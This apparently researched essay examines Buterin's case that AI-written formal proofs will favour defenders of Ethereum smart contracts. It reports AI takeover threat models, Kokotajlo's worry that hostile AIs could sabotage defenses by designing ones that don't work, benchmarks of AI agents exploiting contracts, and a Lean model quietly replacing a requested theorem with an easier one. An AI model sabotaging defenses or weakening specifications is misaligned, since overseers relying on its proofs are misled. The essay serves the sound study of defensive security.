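# Vitalik Buterin's defensive-acceleration case for AI-assisted formal verification of smart contracts

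## Defensive acceleration and the place of computer security in it

Defensive acceleration, or d/acc, is the view that people should speed up technology selectively, giving priority to inventions that protect people without concentrating power. Vitalik Buterin introduced the name in *My techno-optimism* (2023). Computer security was part of the idea from the beginning, and by May 2026 Buterin was predicting that AI would help defenders of code more than attackers. His reason was that AI can write proofs that the most critical code does what it should, and a computer can check them, a technique called formal verification. Buterin's interest in it is partly professional, since he co-founded Ethereum, where one programming mistake can cost users millions of dollars.

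### Ethereum and the price of a bug

Ethereum is a blockchain, a shared ledger that thousands of computers keep in agreement with no bank or company in charge. Buterin created it at 19, and Fortune (2023) ranked it as the second most valuable blockchain in the world. The ledger records balances and also stores programs called smart contracts, which hold and move money by their own rules. A lending contract, for example, takes deposits, pays out loans and sells a borrower's collateral with no employee involved. Often nobody can change a smart contract after its developers deploy it. Fortune (2026) credits Ethereum with popularizing smart contracts and giving rise to thousands of projects backed by billions of dollars.

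Each computer on the network, called a node, runs the contracts itself, and all the nodes must reach the same result. The Ethereum Virtual Machine (EVM) is the set of rules that determines that result, instruction by instruction.

This arrangement makes bugs unusually expensive. Anyone can download a contract's code and look for mistakes at leisure, without touching a live system or setting off an alarm. The contract holds the money directly, so a thief who finds the right mistake can take the funds, and no bank can cancel the payment. By contrast, someone who breaks into a company's web server still has to turn that access into cash.

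Undoing a theft on Ethereum is hard because it can require the community to change the network's rules. In 2016 an attacker drained tens of millions of dollars' worth of ether, Ethereum's currency, from The DAO, an investment fund that ran as a smart contract. The community changed Ethereum's rules to return the money. The next year a bug froze roughly half a million ether in wallets that used code from the company Parity, but the community declined to step in. Buterin lists both among the contentious decisions of the period.

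The software that nodes run can fail too. In *Ethereum in 30 minutes*, Buterin recalls a month of attacks in 2016 when someone would find a bug in the node software, the whole chain would stop, developers would fix the bug, and a few days later someone would find another.

### What d/acc claims

*My techno-optimism* was a reply to a manifesto by the venture capitalist Marc Andreessen, who had called for renewed enthusiasm about technology in general. Buterin shares much of that enthusiasm. He thinks the benefits of technology have far outweighed the harms and that even a decade of delay does great harm. But he thinks the direction of progress matters, that the profit motive alone won't lead to the right direction, and that AI is a special case because it may produce minds more capable than human ones.

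Buterin's central distinction is between technologies that make it easier to attack other people and technologies that make it easier to defend against attack. A world where defense is easy is safer, and Buterin claims that free and decentralized societies also do better in it. Switzerland could give its cantons so much power partly because mountains protected it, while the open Eurasian steppe produced conquerors. The mechanism is easier to see with computers, because governments have less reason to invade everyone's privacy in pursuit of each hacker if machines are hard to break into.

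The historical evidence for this is suggestive at best. Afghanistan is also mountainous and hard to conquer, but it is not a model of liberal government. Easy defense may help a free society survive but do little to create one.

Buterin sorts defense into four fields. In the physical world, he separates large-scale defense, which for him means resilient infrastructure more than weapons, from defense against disease. In the world of information, he separates two fields by how easily reasonable people can agree on who the attacker is. Cyber defense protects against attacks where everybody agrees, such as breaking into a wallet, while info defense deals with cases where people disagree, such as misinformation and many scams.

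Buterin is more optimistic than most about cyber defense. He grants that computer security is in a poor state, but points out that anyone able to hack users' wallets could have anonymously stolen hundreds of billions of dollars in cryptocurrency, and that most of it has remained safe for over a decade. He credits secure chips in phones, browsers that isolate the programs they run, hardened operating systems and alternatives to passwords. He also includes blockchains, because they let people keep money and shared records without depending on a central operator, and zero-knowledge proofs, which use cryptography to show that a statement is true without revealing anything else. For example, a person could prove citizenship of a country without disclosing which citizen they are. His 2023 list does not include formal verification.

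*d/acc: one year later* (Buterin, 2025) explains defensive acceleration by removing one part of it at a time. Without the preference for defense, it becomes accelerationism with many players. That may prevent one faction from ruling everybody, but if attack stays easy, people live with a constant risk of catastrophe, or of a protector who takes permanent charge. Without decentralization, a central authority provides the safety. Buterin objects that the center is often the source of the danger, and he cites government-funded virus research and the World Health Organization's slowness to acknowledge that Covid was airborne. Without acceleration, society slows down, which gives up real benefits and rewards whoever cheats. He allows that slowing down has worked in some cases, including nuclear non-proliferation, but doesn't expect it to work forever.

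Much of this has a precedent in differential technology development, a proposal familiar in effective altruism to build protective technologies before dangerous ones. In *Notes on Vitalik Buterin's techno-optimism*, the scientist and writer Nielsen (2023) calls Buterin's essay a thoughtful account of what taking that proposal seriously would involve. Nielsen also points out that safety is often a public good, which markets undersupply because it benefits everyone, and that Buterin had not said what would change that.

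### How formal verification came in

Ethereum is part of an answer to Nielsen, because its developers have their own reasons to pay for better security. In the January 2025 essay, Buterin says formal verification and software and hardware security help both crypto projects and society. This work makes Ethereum and its wallets safer, and it makes everyone less exposed to cyberattacks, potentially including those by a superintelligent AI. He lists hacking among the ways an AI might take over the world, along with engineered plagues and mass persuasion.

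Buterin had already sketched the reasoning in a July 2024 interview with 80,000 Hours, a nonprofit whose podcast covers global risks. He said AI might help produce bug-free code and mathematical proofs that the code has certain properties. If everyone, good or bad, had an infinitely capable bug finder, he argued, every developer would include it in the automatic checks run before release, so the bugs would be gone before an attacker saw the program.

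*My response to AI 2027* (Buterin, July 2025) develops the point. AI 2027 is a scenario by Daniel Kokotajlo, Scott Alexander and others; in its darker ending, one AI system gets far ahead and kills nearly everyone in 2030. Buterin objects that the scenario gives the leading AI enormous powers while leaving everybody else's defenses roughly where they are today. In computer security, he expects the "endgame" to be "very defense-favoring". He concedes that in the short term, attackers would find many bugs if only they had a superhuman bug finder, so his optimism depends on defenders having comparable tools.

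Buterin's empirical support is thin. He relies mainly on a decline in bugs per thousand lines of code and on progress in isolating programs from each other. The bug figures come from a survey by an AI research tool and assume top-quality security practice. A lower rate per line doesn't mean fewer bugs if programs keep growing, and Buterin expects developers of less critical software to use the gains to write more of it.

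That is one of two reasons he gives why bugs will persist. The other is that human intentions are complicated, so the hard part is often specifying what a program should do. He thinks neither reason applies to a question like whether an attacker can take full control of a life-sustaining computer. Smart contracts fit that exemption less well, because the intended rules for who may withdraw how much, and under what conditions, can themselves be complicated.

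Buterin acknowledges that very smart people in cybersecurity are mostly less optimistic than he is. Even if they are right, he argues, and millions of superintelligent AIs can't write code free of security flaws, then superintelligence is much weaker than the AI 2027 scenario assumes. This argument works only against that scenario.

### What "defense-favored" means

Buterin uses the term loosely. *You don't understand the offense-defense balance*, an essay by The Course Correct on the Effective Altruism Forum, defines it more precisely. Let *x* be what an attacker must spend to achieve some objective, and *y* what the defender must spend to protect against it. The conflict is defense-favored when *x*/*y* is greater than 1, meaning that the defender needs to spend less than the attacker.

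The ratio depends on who is attacking and what they want. In the essay's example, a country that wants half of its mountainous neighbor faces a ratio of 3:1, but if it wants the whole country the ratio drops to 1:1, because the neighbor's small population can't cover all the ground. When either rival might strike first, the essay multiplies the ratios for the two directions of attack. If the mountain country could attack at 1:6, the product is 3/1 × 1/6 = 1/2, and both sides have a reason to prefer attack even though one of the two invasions would be unfavorable to the attacker. Attacks on smart contracts go in only one direction, so they don't require this multiplication.

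The definition also shows that Buterin's bug-finder argument depends on finding every bug. Suppose a scan costs both sides the same. If it catches every bug, the developer pays for one scan and the attacker can spend any amount and find nothing, so *x*/*y* has no upper limit. If it catches 99 bugs in 100, the attacker needs only one of the remaining bugs and can keep looking for as long as the prize justifies the expense. A search is rarely complete, but a proof is complete for the property it covers. Scans and proofs done before release don't help contracts that are already deployed and can't be changed, and attackers can use the new tools on those contracts immediately.

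Buterin's argument that d/acc can protect society at large, and not only Ethereum, also depends on strong defense in some fields making up for weak defense in others. Rob Wiblin, the 80,000 Hours host, raised an objection from the computer scientist Wei Dai that AI will speed up all research, and a single field that favors attack could be enough to cause human extinction. Buterin answered that fields that favor defense can compensate, as has happened many times. He said that cannons defeated castles, but it isn't clear that physical warfare as a whole favors attack more than it did a thousand years ago.

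That answer is weak, because nuclear weapons are hard to reconcile with it and a perfectly secure computer doesn't stop a virus from spreading between people. *AI offense defense balance in a multipolar world*, also on the EA Forum, agrees with Wei Dai that the whole defense can fail if hostile AI wins in any one field sufficient for takeover, though it still recommends layered defenses as the most promising approach. The Course Correct goes further and gives a case in which defense backfires. A country walls itself off, and a neighbor that had held back its biological weapons for fear of infecting its own people can now use them. The defense-to-offense ratio against the first rival improves to 3:1, while the ratio against the neighbor falls to 1:50. Their geometric mean, √(3 × 0.02), is about 0.24, so the system as a whole favors attack, although the essay leaves open whether averaging is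 the right way to combine the ratios.

Whether strong computer security can make up for weak defenses in other fields depends on how the fields connect. An attacker might have a 50% chance of success through computers and, independently, a 50% chance through biology. If either route is enough, the attacker succeeds 75% of the time, and perfect computer security only lowers that to 50%. If the attacker needs both, perfect computer security lowers the chance from 25% to zero. Buterin's reply to AI 2027 supports the second case. He says that air filters, pathogen detectors and similar defenses work only if a hostile AI can't hack them all and switch them off. Secure code is then necessary for the other defenses to work, but it can't replace them.

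### If AI arrives first

The criticism Buterin found most compelling came from people who work on AI safety. They said defensive technology is a fine project for the next half century, but human-level AI may be three years away and superintelligence another three after that. In that case, they argued, governments have to slow down the bad technologies as well as speeding up the good ones, with regulation that powerful people won't like.

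In the 80,000 Hours interview, Buterin had mostly replied that his own expectations ranged from five years to five hundred, and that anyone who wants to buy time should know what the time is for. By January 2025 he had proposed a first step, which was legal liability for harm, on users first and then on the companies that deploy and develop AI. He also suggested holding the owners of equipment liable if an AI hijacks it to do catastrophic damage. This proposal bears most directly on computer security, because it would give everyone who runs a server a reason to harden it.

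If liability proved too weak, Buterin would want the ability to cut the world's available computing power by 90 to 99% for a year or two. Industrial AI hardware would contain a chip that needs weekly signatures from three international bodies, at least one of them without military ties. The signatures would work for all machines or none, so nobody could exempt a favored user. That matters to him because he considers militaries the most likely source of disaster, and ordinary regulation tends to exempt them.

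He calls both measures stopgaps. In about five years, a laptop will probably be able to do whatever a supercomputer can do today, so the pause is worth having only if people use it to build defenses.

Kokotajlo (2025), in *Vitalik's Response to AI 2027*, agrees that longer timelines leave more room for defensive technology, but expects power to be so concentrated by the critical moment that a six-month lead could decide the outcome. He also warns that if the most capable AIs are all hostile, people will have to rely on them for defenses, and they can sabotage the effort by designing ones that don't work. Tom Davidson, replying in the same thread, is more hopeful. He suggests that a company could compare its AI's list of promising defenses with one from human experts and treat a conspicuous omission as a warning. Kokotajlo thinks the people in charge wouldn't agree on what an omission meant.

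Formal verification resists sabotage better than most of the defenses on Buterin's list. People can check a proof from an untrustworthy AI with a program that the AI had no part in writing, whereas they would need some other way to find out whether a vaccine design from that AI works. They still have little time to decide what to prove and to install the proven code before an attacker exploits the old version.

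## How a proof can show that code is correct, and what AI changes

*Formal Verification in the Ethereum Protocol*, a 2024 panel at Ethereum's developer conference, Devcon, started from Buterin's remark that "ethereum's biggest technical risk probably is bugs in code". The panel discussed formal verification, which few projects had adopted. It uses a computer-checked proof to show that a program has a stated property for all inputs. This is possible because a program is a mathematical object whose rules fix what it will do with any input, so a claim about its behavior can be a theorem.

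### Tests, audits, types and proofs

A test runs a program on chosen inputs and compares the results with the right answers. In an audit, specialists read the code for mistakes. Both find many bugs, but neither shows when the search is complete. Clark Barrett, a Stanford computer scientist who co-founded a verification company, describes the main difference between these methods and verification as "how do you know when you're done" in Latent Space's *The War Against Slop and an Emerging Weapon to Fight it*.

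Type checking comes closer to proof. A type checker examines a program without running it and confirms, for example, that a function expecting a number never receives text. This check covers every input, but it is crude, so a function that subtracts when it should add still passes. Formal verification also covers every input and lets people state much more exact properties.

Buterin (2026), in *A shallow dive into formal verification*, treats tests, types and proofs as versions of the same method, in which programmers express their intention several times in different forms and a machine checks that the forms agree. He compares this to checking units in physics. Someone who calculates an acceleration and gets an answer in meters per second knows there is a mistake, even without knowing the right answer.

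### What goes into a proof

Buterin introduces proofs with the Fibonacci sequence (1, 1, 2, 3, 5, 8 and so on), where each number is the sum of the previous two. He uses it to show that every third number is even and the rest are odd. The first three numbers are odd, odd, even. If any block of three follows that pattern, the next block starts with odd + even = odd, continues with even + odd = odd, and ends with odd + odd = even. The pattern therefore repeats forever, so a few lines of reasoning are enough to prove the claim for infinitely many numbers.

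The same argument works in Lean, a programming language and proof assistant, which is software for writing proofs and checking them mechanically. The author writes a program that computes Fibonacci numbers, then a specification, which states precisely what the program must do, in this case the claim about odd and even numbers. The author then writes the proof, and built-in procedures can fill in routine arithmetic. Finally, a checker called the kernel goes through every step and accepts or rejects the proof. Leonardo de Moura started Lean in 2013, and Lean (2026) reports more than 270,000 theorems by over 750 contributors.

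A proof's guarantee still depends on a trusted computing base, which is everything that must be correct for the guarantee to hold but that the proof does not check. It includes the specification, the mathematical description of the processor, the physical hardware and the kernel.

Kernel bugs are a real concern because they can make a checker accept a false theorem. After AI agents turned out to be good at finding vulnerabilities in Lean's kernel, its developers published two postmortems on kernel bugs in August 2026. De Moura (2026) explains in *Lean Now Ships with Verified Kernels* that, in response, Lean now comes with four additional kernels, so users can check the same proof several times. Claude, Anthropic's AI model, wrote one of them under heavy human supervision and proved it consistent. Using the official kernel to check that proof sounds circular, but a false theorem would now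 have to get past several independently built programs.

### Adding two numbers

Yoichi Hirai, who has worked on program verification for about ten years, is using AI to build a version of the EVM with proofs. The project, evm-asm, uses RISC-V assembly code, which consists of basic instructions for one type of processor. In zkSecurity's *The Final Form of Software Development*, Hirai shows how evm-asm handles addition.

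The EVM keeps 256-bit numbers on a stack. Its addition instruction replaces the top two, *a* and *b*, with their sum. The RISC-V code can add only 64 bits at a time, so it splits each number into four pieces and adds them from the lowest up, carrying as people do on paper.

The lowest pair takes five instructions: load a piece of *a*, load a piece of *b*, add them, work out the carry, and store the result over *b*. Each of the other three pairs takes eight, because the code must also add the incoming carry, check whether that addition overflowed, and combine the two possible carries. A final instruction drops *a* from the stack by moving the stack pointer, which holds the address of the top of the stack, forward by 32 bytes. The total is 5 + 8 + 8 + 8 + 1 = 30 instructions.

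The processor discards anything that doesn't fit in 64 bits, so the code detects a carry by checking whether the sum is smaller than one of the numbers added. Suppose *a* is 2¹²⁸ − 1 and *b* is 1. The two lowest pieces of *a* are then as large as they can be, and its other pieces are zero.

| Pair of pieces | Sum of the pieces | After adding the incoming carry | Outgoing carry |
|---|---|---|---|
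| Lowest | (2⁶⁴ − 1) + 1, which wraps to 0 | no incoming carry | 1 |
| Second | (2⁶⁴ − 1) + 0 = 2⁶⁴ − 1 | wraps to 0 | 1 |
| Third | 0 + 0 = 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Highest | 0 + 0 = 0 | 0 | 0 |

The 1 in the third piece stands for 2¹²⁸, which is the right answer. The second pair overflows only when the code adds the incoming carry. If a programmer forgot to check for that overflow, the program would return 0.

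Random tests would almost certainly miss this mistake. It matters only when the second or third pair adds up to exactly 2⁶⁴ − 1 and a carry comes in from below, which happens for about one random input in 2⁶⁴. A tester trying a billion inputs per second would need almost 600 years on average to find one. An experienced tester or a thief might think of trying this case deliberately.

Hirai's specification describes the machine before and after the code runs. Before, the stack pointer holds an address *sp*, the memory at *sp* holds *a*, and the memory at *sp* + 32 holds *b*. After, the stack pointer holds *sp* + 32, and the memory there holds *a* + *b* as a 256-bit number. The proof takes 20 more lines.

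There are 2⁵¹² possible pairs of inputs, far too many for any computer to try. The proof covers them all because *a* and *b* stand for arbitrary numbers. The reasoning about the carry shows how that can work. Take any two 64-bit pieces *x* and *y*:

- If *x* + *y* is less than 2⁶⁴, it fits. The result is at least *y*, so the comparison correctly gives no carry.
- Otherwise the processor returns *x* + *y* − 2⁶⁴. This is less than *y*, because *x* is less than 2⁶⁴, so the comparison correctly gives a carry.

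There are no other cases. The two additions within a pair cannot both overflow, because if the first one wraps, its result is at most 2⁶⁴ − 2, and adding the incoming 1 to that does not overflow.

### One version to read and another to run

Buterin wants to apply this approach much more widely. Programmers mostly gave up assembly decades ago because high-level languages are easier to write and understand, even though the resulting programs run slower. The same code had to suit both the reader and the machine. He proposes two versions instead. AI writes one purely for speed, the other is as readable as possible, and a proof shows that they always behave the same way. A user's computer checks the proof once and then only needs to run the fast version.

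In evm-asm, the readable version is an EVM written in Lean. Speed matters because of ZK-EVMs, which produce cryptographic proofs that a computer executed Ethereum transactions correctly. They typically do this by proving the execution of a RISC-V program, and developers want to prove a whole block of transactions within seconds. Correctness matters even more than usual because, as Hirai points out, investigators would have little except meaningless-looking cryptographic data after a failure and might never find out what went wrong.

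Hirai considered more conventional options. CompCert, a C compiler with a correctness proof, produces code that runs about 10 to 20% slower than code from an older version of the standard compiler GCC with optimization on. The Rust language still lacks a finished specification, so it isn't entirely clear what a proof about a Rust program would prove.

Writing assembly directly also removes the compiler from the trusted computing base. Dafny (2025) gives compiler errors as a reason to verify EVM bytecode, the low-level form in which smart contracts run, and not just the source code.

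Hirai calls assembly plus Lean the "final form" of software development because people can translate every other language and optimization technique into it. The name is partly a joke, and programmers may not want to translate everything even if they can. The method depends on the readable version being correct. Buterin concedes that ten provably equivalent EVMs could all share one fatal flaw, though he thinks that is much less likely than a flaw in some EVM in use today.

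### Where proofs are worth the effort

According to Buterin, formal verification works best when the goal is much simpler than the implementation. Addition is an example, because the goal is just *a* + *b* but the implementation has 30 instructions.

His main example is the STARK, a cryptographic proof that a computation was done correctly. Checking the proof is much quicker than repeating the computation. STARK software is very complex, but its central security property can be stated in one sentence. If someone presents a valid STARK that program *P* turns input *x* into output *y*, then either *P*(*x*) = *y* or somebody has broken the hash function, a cryptographic tool that makes short fingerprints of data. People can check that this is the property they want without understanding the software. The theorem doesn't show that the hash function is secure, so that is what they still have to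 worry about.

The EVM as a whole meets the condition less well because it has about 150 kinds of instruction, which makes its specification a substantial program in itself. It is still a better candidate than most software. Nethermind's *Formal Verification and the Economics of Correctness* recommends concentrating verification on components whose failure would be catastrophic, and calls virtual machines one of the cleaner cases because their boundaries are explicit and their specifications fairly stable.

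Buterin's essay points to several projects in this area, at an early stage or with little detail about their progress:

- **ArkLib** aims to produce a fully verified STARK implementation. In May 2026, Buterin described this as something the project was still trying to do.
- **Vyper and Verity** are his two examples of formal verification for smart contract languages. Work at this level aims to let developers prove things about the contracts they write. He reports no finished result for either.
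- **evm-asm** had proofs for some parts of the EVM when Hirai described it, but not for the whole.

There has been more progress on RISC-V zero-knowledge virtual machines, the kind of system that would run evm-asm's code. Nethermind reports completing the first known proof of functional correctness for these machines.

### Cheap proofs from unreliable authors

Hirai's idea appeared in a 2013 paper that proposed using the proof assistant Coq, now called Rocq, for assembly programming. Hirai read it about ten years ago but did not try the method then because writing the proofs by hand would have taken too long. AI agents now do that work, and he reports 200 to 600 code changes a day, many of which he supervises from his phone.

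Other projects have had similar time savings. *Machine-Generated Code Deserves Machine-Checked Proofs* (2026) reports an AI-written compiler proof that took about 96 hours, compared with several months by hand. In mathematics, Anthropic had Claude formalize Fermat's Last Theorem, which took 11 days and produced 13 million lines of Lean. The first attempts failed because the agents lost track of the project and stopped collaborating effectively. They succeeded with a platform that kept a map of the dependencies between theorems, and used it to decide what to prove next.

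AI models' mistakes matter less than usual in proofs, because the kernel rejects any wrong step and the model can try again. The agent can work for hours without supervision, and nobody has to read the proof afterwards. For most other AI-written code, somebody has to check whether the result is right, which can take as long as writing it.

Smaller models can also write proofs. In May 2026, Buterin was running Leanstral, a model specialized in Lean, on his own laptop. He found it slow and slightly less capable than a bigger model, but still very effective. This suits d/acc because developers who can write proofs on their own machines don't depend on a central provider.

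The kernel doesn't check whether the theorem is the one people wanted. Leanstral once replaced the statement Buterin had asked it to prove with an easier one. Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026) warns that AI-generated Lean code needs some tests before anyone relies on it. A person therefore still has to check the final statement and its assumptions.

AI can help write specifications too. Sosso, Arora and Spitters (2026), in *Agentic Proving for Program Verification*, tested Claude Code on a Lean benchmark and judged its specifications "arguably valid" for 98.8% of the problems. Specifying real systems involves harder choices. Tolmach and Klaus (2026), in *The proof is in the spec*, give the example of a queue that several processes use at once. Before proving anything, someone has to decide whether the goal is memory safety, first-in-first-out order or something else, and whether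 to assume the computer can run out of memory. They also describe seL4, an operating-system kernel of about 8,700 lines with a full correctness proof, whose specification took experts years of work "before a single proof mattered". AI has reduced the effort of writing proofs much faster than the effort of making these decisions.

### A test on 123 libraries

The largest demonstration on ordinary software so far is Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026), a study with the verification company Theorem. It covers 123 open-source libraries from OSS-Fuzz, a Google project that looks for bugs by fuzzing (running code on huge numbers of automatically generated inputs and watching for failures).

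The researchers turned existing fuzz tests into theorems. A fuzz test checks that a library behaves properly on the inputs it tries. The corresponding theorem is that the compiled program exits normally, with no crash, memory-safety error or failed assertion, for every input under 64 MB. Claude wrote the proofs and Rocq's kernel checked them. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Details Claude's No-Crash Proofs for 239 Fuzz-Test Entry Points* (2026) reports that the team proved this for 239 entry points, the places where a test calls into a library, in a few weeks.

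*Claude Writes 180 Million Lines of Proofs* (Smith, 2026) gives the size of the proofs in its title, while *Formal Verification is Not Verifiable* (Keles, 2026) puts the project's output at a billion lines. No human team could write or review either amount. Reusing the fuzz tests was a clever way to reduce the specification problem, because developers had already decided what counted as a failure.

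Along the way, Claude found bugs that had gone undetected for years, and it patched bugs in the code. That is impressive because the libraries had already been fuzzed. But the published material also includes specifications for targets that Claude could not prove.

The guarantees apply only to the chosen entry points, in a mathematical model of a single-threaded program running on Linux and RISC-V with a fixed amount of memory. Most deployments use other processors, particularly x86, which is harder to model. However, *Announcing Zellic's and V12's Work on x86 Binary Formal Verification* (Leip, 2026) describes a proof covering the complete run of an x86 program on Linux.

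A bigger limitation for Ethereum is that code can run without crashing and still do the wrong thing. An image library that always produced the wrong picture could satisfy the theorem, and so could a smart contract that paid all its money to a thief.

### Proofs for blockchain software

Even an unfinished proof can expose bugs. Category Labs' *AI-assisted formal verification of real C++ in the Monad execution client* (2026) covers software that executes transactions on the Monad blockchain. In the company's experience, leading AI models often missed bugs in ordinary code review but found them when asked to write Rocq proofs about the code.

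This is one company's account of its own work, not a controlled comparison, but a plausible explanation is that a reviewer can skim over an unusual case, whereas a proof can't be completed until its author has dealt with it. Hirai has noticed that his agents sometimes make mistakes, then discover them when a proof gets stuck. Tolmach and Klaus credit formalization with forcing people and models to state their assumptions.

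Evidence about smart contracts themselves is thinner. One of the clearest examples is *evm-smith*, a project that builds contracts directly in EVM bytecode and proves theorems about them in Lean. Its main theorem is about a contract that holds users' ether and records how many tokens it owes them. If the contract holds at least as much ether as it owes in tokens before any transaction, it still does afterward, given five assumptions about the blockchain and some standard conditions. The project's description doesn't establish that AI wrote the proof.

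This property is much closer to what users care about than the absence of crashes, and it is far simpler than a list of everything the contract might do. It rules out bugs that would leave the contract unable to pay what it owes. It does not by itself rule out a bug that lets a thief move another user's tokens into the thief's own account, because the total owed would stay the same.

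## The argument that provable code favors defenders over AI attackers

Buterin uses the case for proofs to support a forecast about computer security in general. He accepts that AI's skill at finding bugs is a severe problem, but he thinks it is temporary and that defenders will end up better off than they were before AI. His essay doesn't number the steps, but the argument rests on five premises:

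1. A program has finitely many bugs, so defenders can run out of bugs to fix.
2. AI makes proofs cheaper as well as attacks.
3. Once someone has proved a property, attackers can't break it by spending more.
4. The code that needs proofs can stay small.
5. Defenders can survive the period before the proofs are ready.

Buterin is replying to people who think that defenders must outspend attackers on AI, that nobody can be sure of software any more, or that developers should stop publishing their code. He fears that if attackers keep the advantage, security will have to come from economies of scale and from hunting potential attackers around the world. This fear explains why he cares about the outcome, but it isn't evidence for his premises.

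### 1. Bugs can run out

Buterin's main support here comes from Mozilla, which makes the Firefox browser. In the passages he quotes, Mozilla tells other developers that they may have to put aside much of their other work to deal with the bugs AI can find. It argues that this effort will end because defects are finite, and that defenders can now hope to find them all and win decisively.

Mozilla's optimism doesn't rest on formal verification, and Buterin himself notes that the words "formal" and "verification" appear nowhere in its post. He sees proofs as speeding up a decline in vulnerabilities that already has many causes, including better testing, memory-safe languages, and libraries already audited by specialists. But developers can't patch an immutable smart contract the way Mozilla can patch its browser.

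A fixed program has finitely many bugs, but how hard the last ones are to find matters more. Suppose each AI scan independently has a probability *q* of finding a particular bug. The chance that *n* scans all miss it is (1 − *q*)ⁿ. If *q* is 50%, ten scans all miss the bug about once in a thousand times, but if *q* is 0.1%, they all miss it 99% of the time.

The same formula helps answer the first of the pessimistic views. According to a passage Buterin quotes, defenders must spend more tokens (the small units of text by which AI companies usually charge) on hardening a system than attackers spend on exploiting it. But an attacker who arrives after the defender has finished can use only a bug that survived, so the chance of success is at most (1 − *q*)ⁿ, however much the attacker spends. For the bug with *q* = 0.1%, a thousand scans by the defender limit that chance to 37%, and five thousand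 limit it to 0.7%. At an illustrative $1.20 a scan, five thousand scans cost $6,000. A defender who goes first therefore doesn't have to spend as many tokens as the attacker, even without a proof.

This calculation overstates the defenders' advantage. Repeated scans by one model tend to miss the same bugs, so they aren't fully independent. A later model may also take minutes to find a bug that today's models always miss. Developers who can update their code can run the new model and fix what it finds, but the current code of an unchangeable contract has to withstand every future model. New features also bring new bugs. The premise works best for code that rarely changes but that developers can still repair.

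### 2. AI makes proofs cheaper as well as attacks

An attack is worth trying when its chance of success times the payoff exceeds its cost. For example, if a scan costs $1.20 and leads to a working theft 0.1% of the time, the attacker breaks even at $1.20 / 0.001 = $1,200, so any contract holding more than that is worth scanning.

Those numbers are close to what Anthropic researchers measured in December 2025, when they ran AI agents on 2,849 recently deployed contracts with no known flaws, at about $1.22 a run. The agents found two new vulnerabilities, worth $3,694 in simulated thefts. The runs with OpenAI's GPT-5 cost $3,476, so the profit was small, but AI has since become cheaper and more capable. If the price of a scan fell tenfold and the hit rate stayed the same, contracts holding $120 would be worth scanning.

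Agents do much better on contracts that are known to be vulnerable. On SCONE-bench, the same researchers' collection of 405 contracts that real attackers had exploited, AI models produced working exploits for 207, or 51%. EVMbench, which OpenAI and the crypto investment firm Paradigm published in February 2026, tests detecting and patching flaws as well as exploiting them. GPT-5.3-Codex succeeded at 72% of the exploit tasks, compared with 32% for GPT-5, a model about six months older. Agents were weaker at detecting and patching, partly because an auditor has to keep looking after finding the first exploitable bug, while a thief can stop there. These results are best read as a minimum for what attackers can do now.

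A proof reduces the probability of success to zero, but only for attacks that would violate the proved property. If a proof rules out 80% of the ways to rob the contract in the first example, the hit rate falls from 0.1% to 0.02%, and the break-even value rises from $1,200 to $6,000. That protects a small contract, but one holding $10 million would still offer attackers an expected $2,000 for each $1.20 scan. What the proof leaves out therefore matters a great deal for rich contracts.

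AI has made defenders' work easier too, but it helps much more with writing proofs than with deciding what to prove. Thieves can build one scanning system and use it on thousands of contracts, while the developers of each unusual contract have to work out their own specification. Standard contracts, such as simple tokens, are easier to defend because many teams can share one specification. Buterin is right that AI helps both sides, but that doesn't mean it helps them equally.

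Hiding the code, which some people prefer as a defense, may soon do little to delay attackers. In *Cybersecurity in the Age of Instant Software*, published on Schneier on Security, the security expert Bruce Schneier expects open-source software to be the most heavily targeted, because vulnerabilities are easier to find in source code. But he also believes that AI tools will soon be good enough to find them by analyzing a copy of the finished product.

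Keeping source code secret would help even less on Ethereum. Every node has to run a contract, so developers can't hide its bytecode. They can withhold only the readable source code, which makes the contract harder to understand for users and independent reviewers as well as for thieves. Buterin also objects to secrecy in principle, because he wants people to be able to trust code without trusting the organization that wrote it.

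### 3. More spending can't break a proved property

The third pessimistic view is that AI has made software probabilistic. In another passage Buterin quotes, the writer says the industry depended on deterministic code that people could write, test and rely on. The writer adds that people at the companies that use AI most heavily now trust the code to work without knowing how likely that is.

Trail of Bits' *Can chatbots craft correct code?* (2025) explains why AI-written code is hard to predict. A model asked to "add error handling" to a function might catch exceptions, validate the inputs, return error codes or keep a log, and it might choose differently the next time. Setting the model's temperature, which controls randomness, to zero doesn't solve the problem, because an update to the model can change its behavior. Requests are also ambiguous. A request to fix "the authentication bug"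 doesn't specify which security properties the fix must preserve or what kind of attacker to expect.

Buterin replies that "formal verification gives you back accuracy" (*Buterin Warns AI Exploits May Force Crypto Into A Math-Proof Era*). A proof is about the finished program, so it doesn't matter how erratic the author was. A deployed smart contract is also deterministic, even if a model wrote it. But the ambiguity remains, because somebody has to turn the vague request into an exact specification.

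One theorem in Buterin's essay shows why an attacker can't win just by spending more. It concerns a variant of SPHINCS, a family of digital signatures designed to resist quantum computers. The signer turns a fingerprint of the message into a list of digits. For each digit, the signer hashes a secret number as many times as the digit indicates and publishes the result. Anyone can hash a published value again, which raises its digit by one. Lowering a digit would mean running the hash function backward, which should be infeasible.

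This creates an obvious opening for a forger. Suppose the digits run from 0 to 3 and the signer has signed the list 1, 2, 0. The forger can hash the second value once more and obtain values for 1, 3, 0, a different message. The scheme blocks this with a checksum, which adds up how far each digit is below the maximum and writes the total in base 4:

| Message digits | Distances from 3 | Total | Checksum digits |
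|---|---|---|---|
| 1, 2, 0 | 2 + 1 + 3 | 6 | 1, 2 |
| 1, 3, 0 | 2 + 0 + 3 | 5 | 1, 1 |

The signer signs the checksum digits in the same way. To forge the second message, the attacker would have to lower the last checksum digit from 2 to 1, which requires reversing the hash function. The same problem arises with any other pair of messages. If the forger raises some message digits and lowers none, the checksum falls, and a smaller checksum must have at least one smaller digit. The Lean theorem proves this for every pair of different fingerprints of the same length, provided the checksum has enough digits, so an attacker could not find an exception with any amount of computing power.

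Proofs in cryptography often state what an attacker would have to break instead. Buterin cites a project that is trying to prove the security of the messaging app Signal. Its theorem compares two advantages, which measure how much better than guessing someone can do:

advantage against Signal's key exchange ≤ advantage against DDH

Cryptographers believe that decisional Diffie-Hellman (DDH), a mathematical problem, is hard to solve. If an eavesdropper could distinguish the secret key that two Signal users agree on from a random one, the same method would give an equally good attack on DDH. This theorem covers only passive attackers, who listen but don't alter messages.

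The strongest of the five premises is that more money doesn't help attackers defeat a valid proof. They have to spend it attacking the proof's assumptions or something the proof doesn't cover.

### 4. The code that needs proofs can stay small

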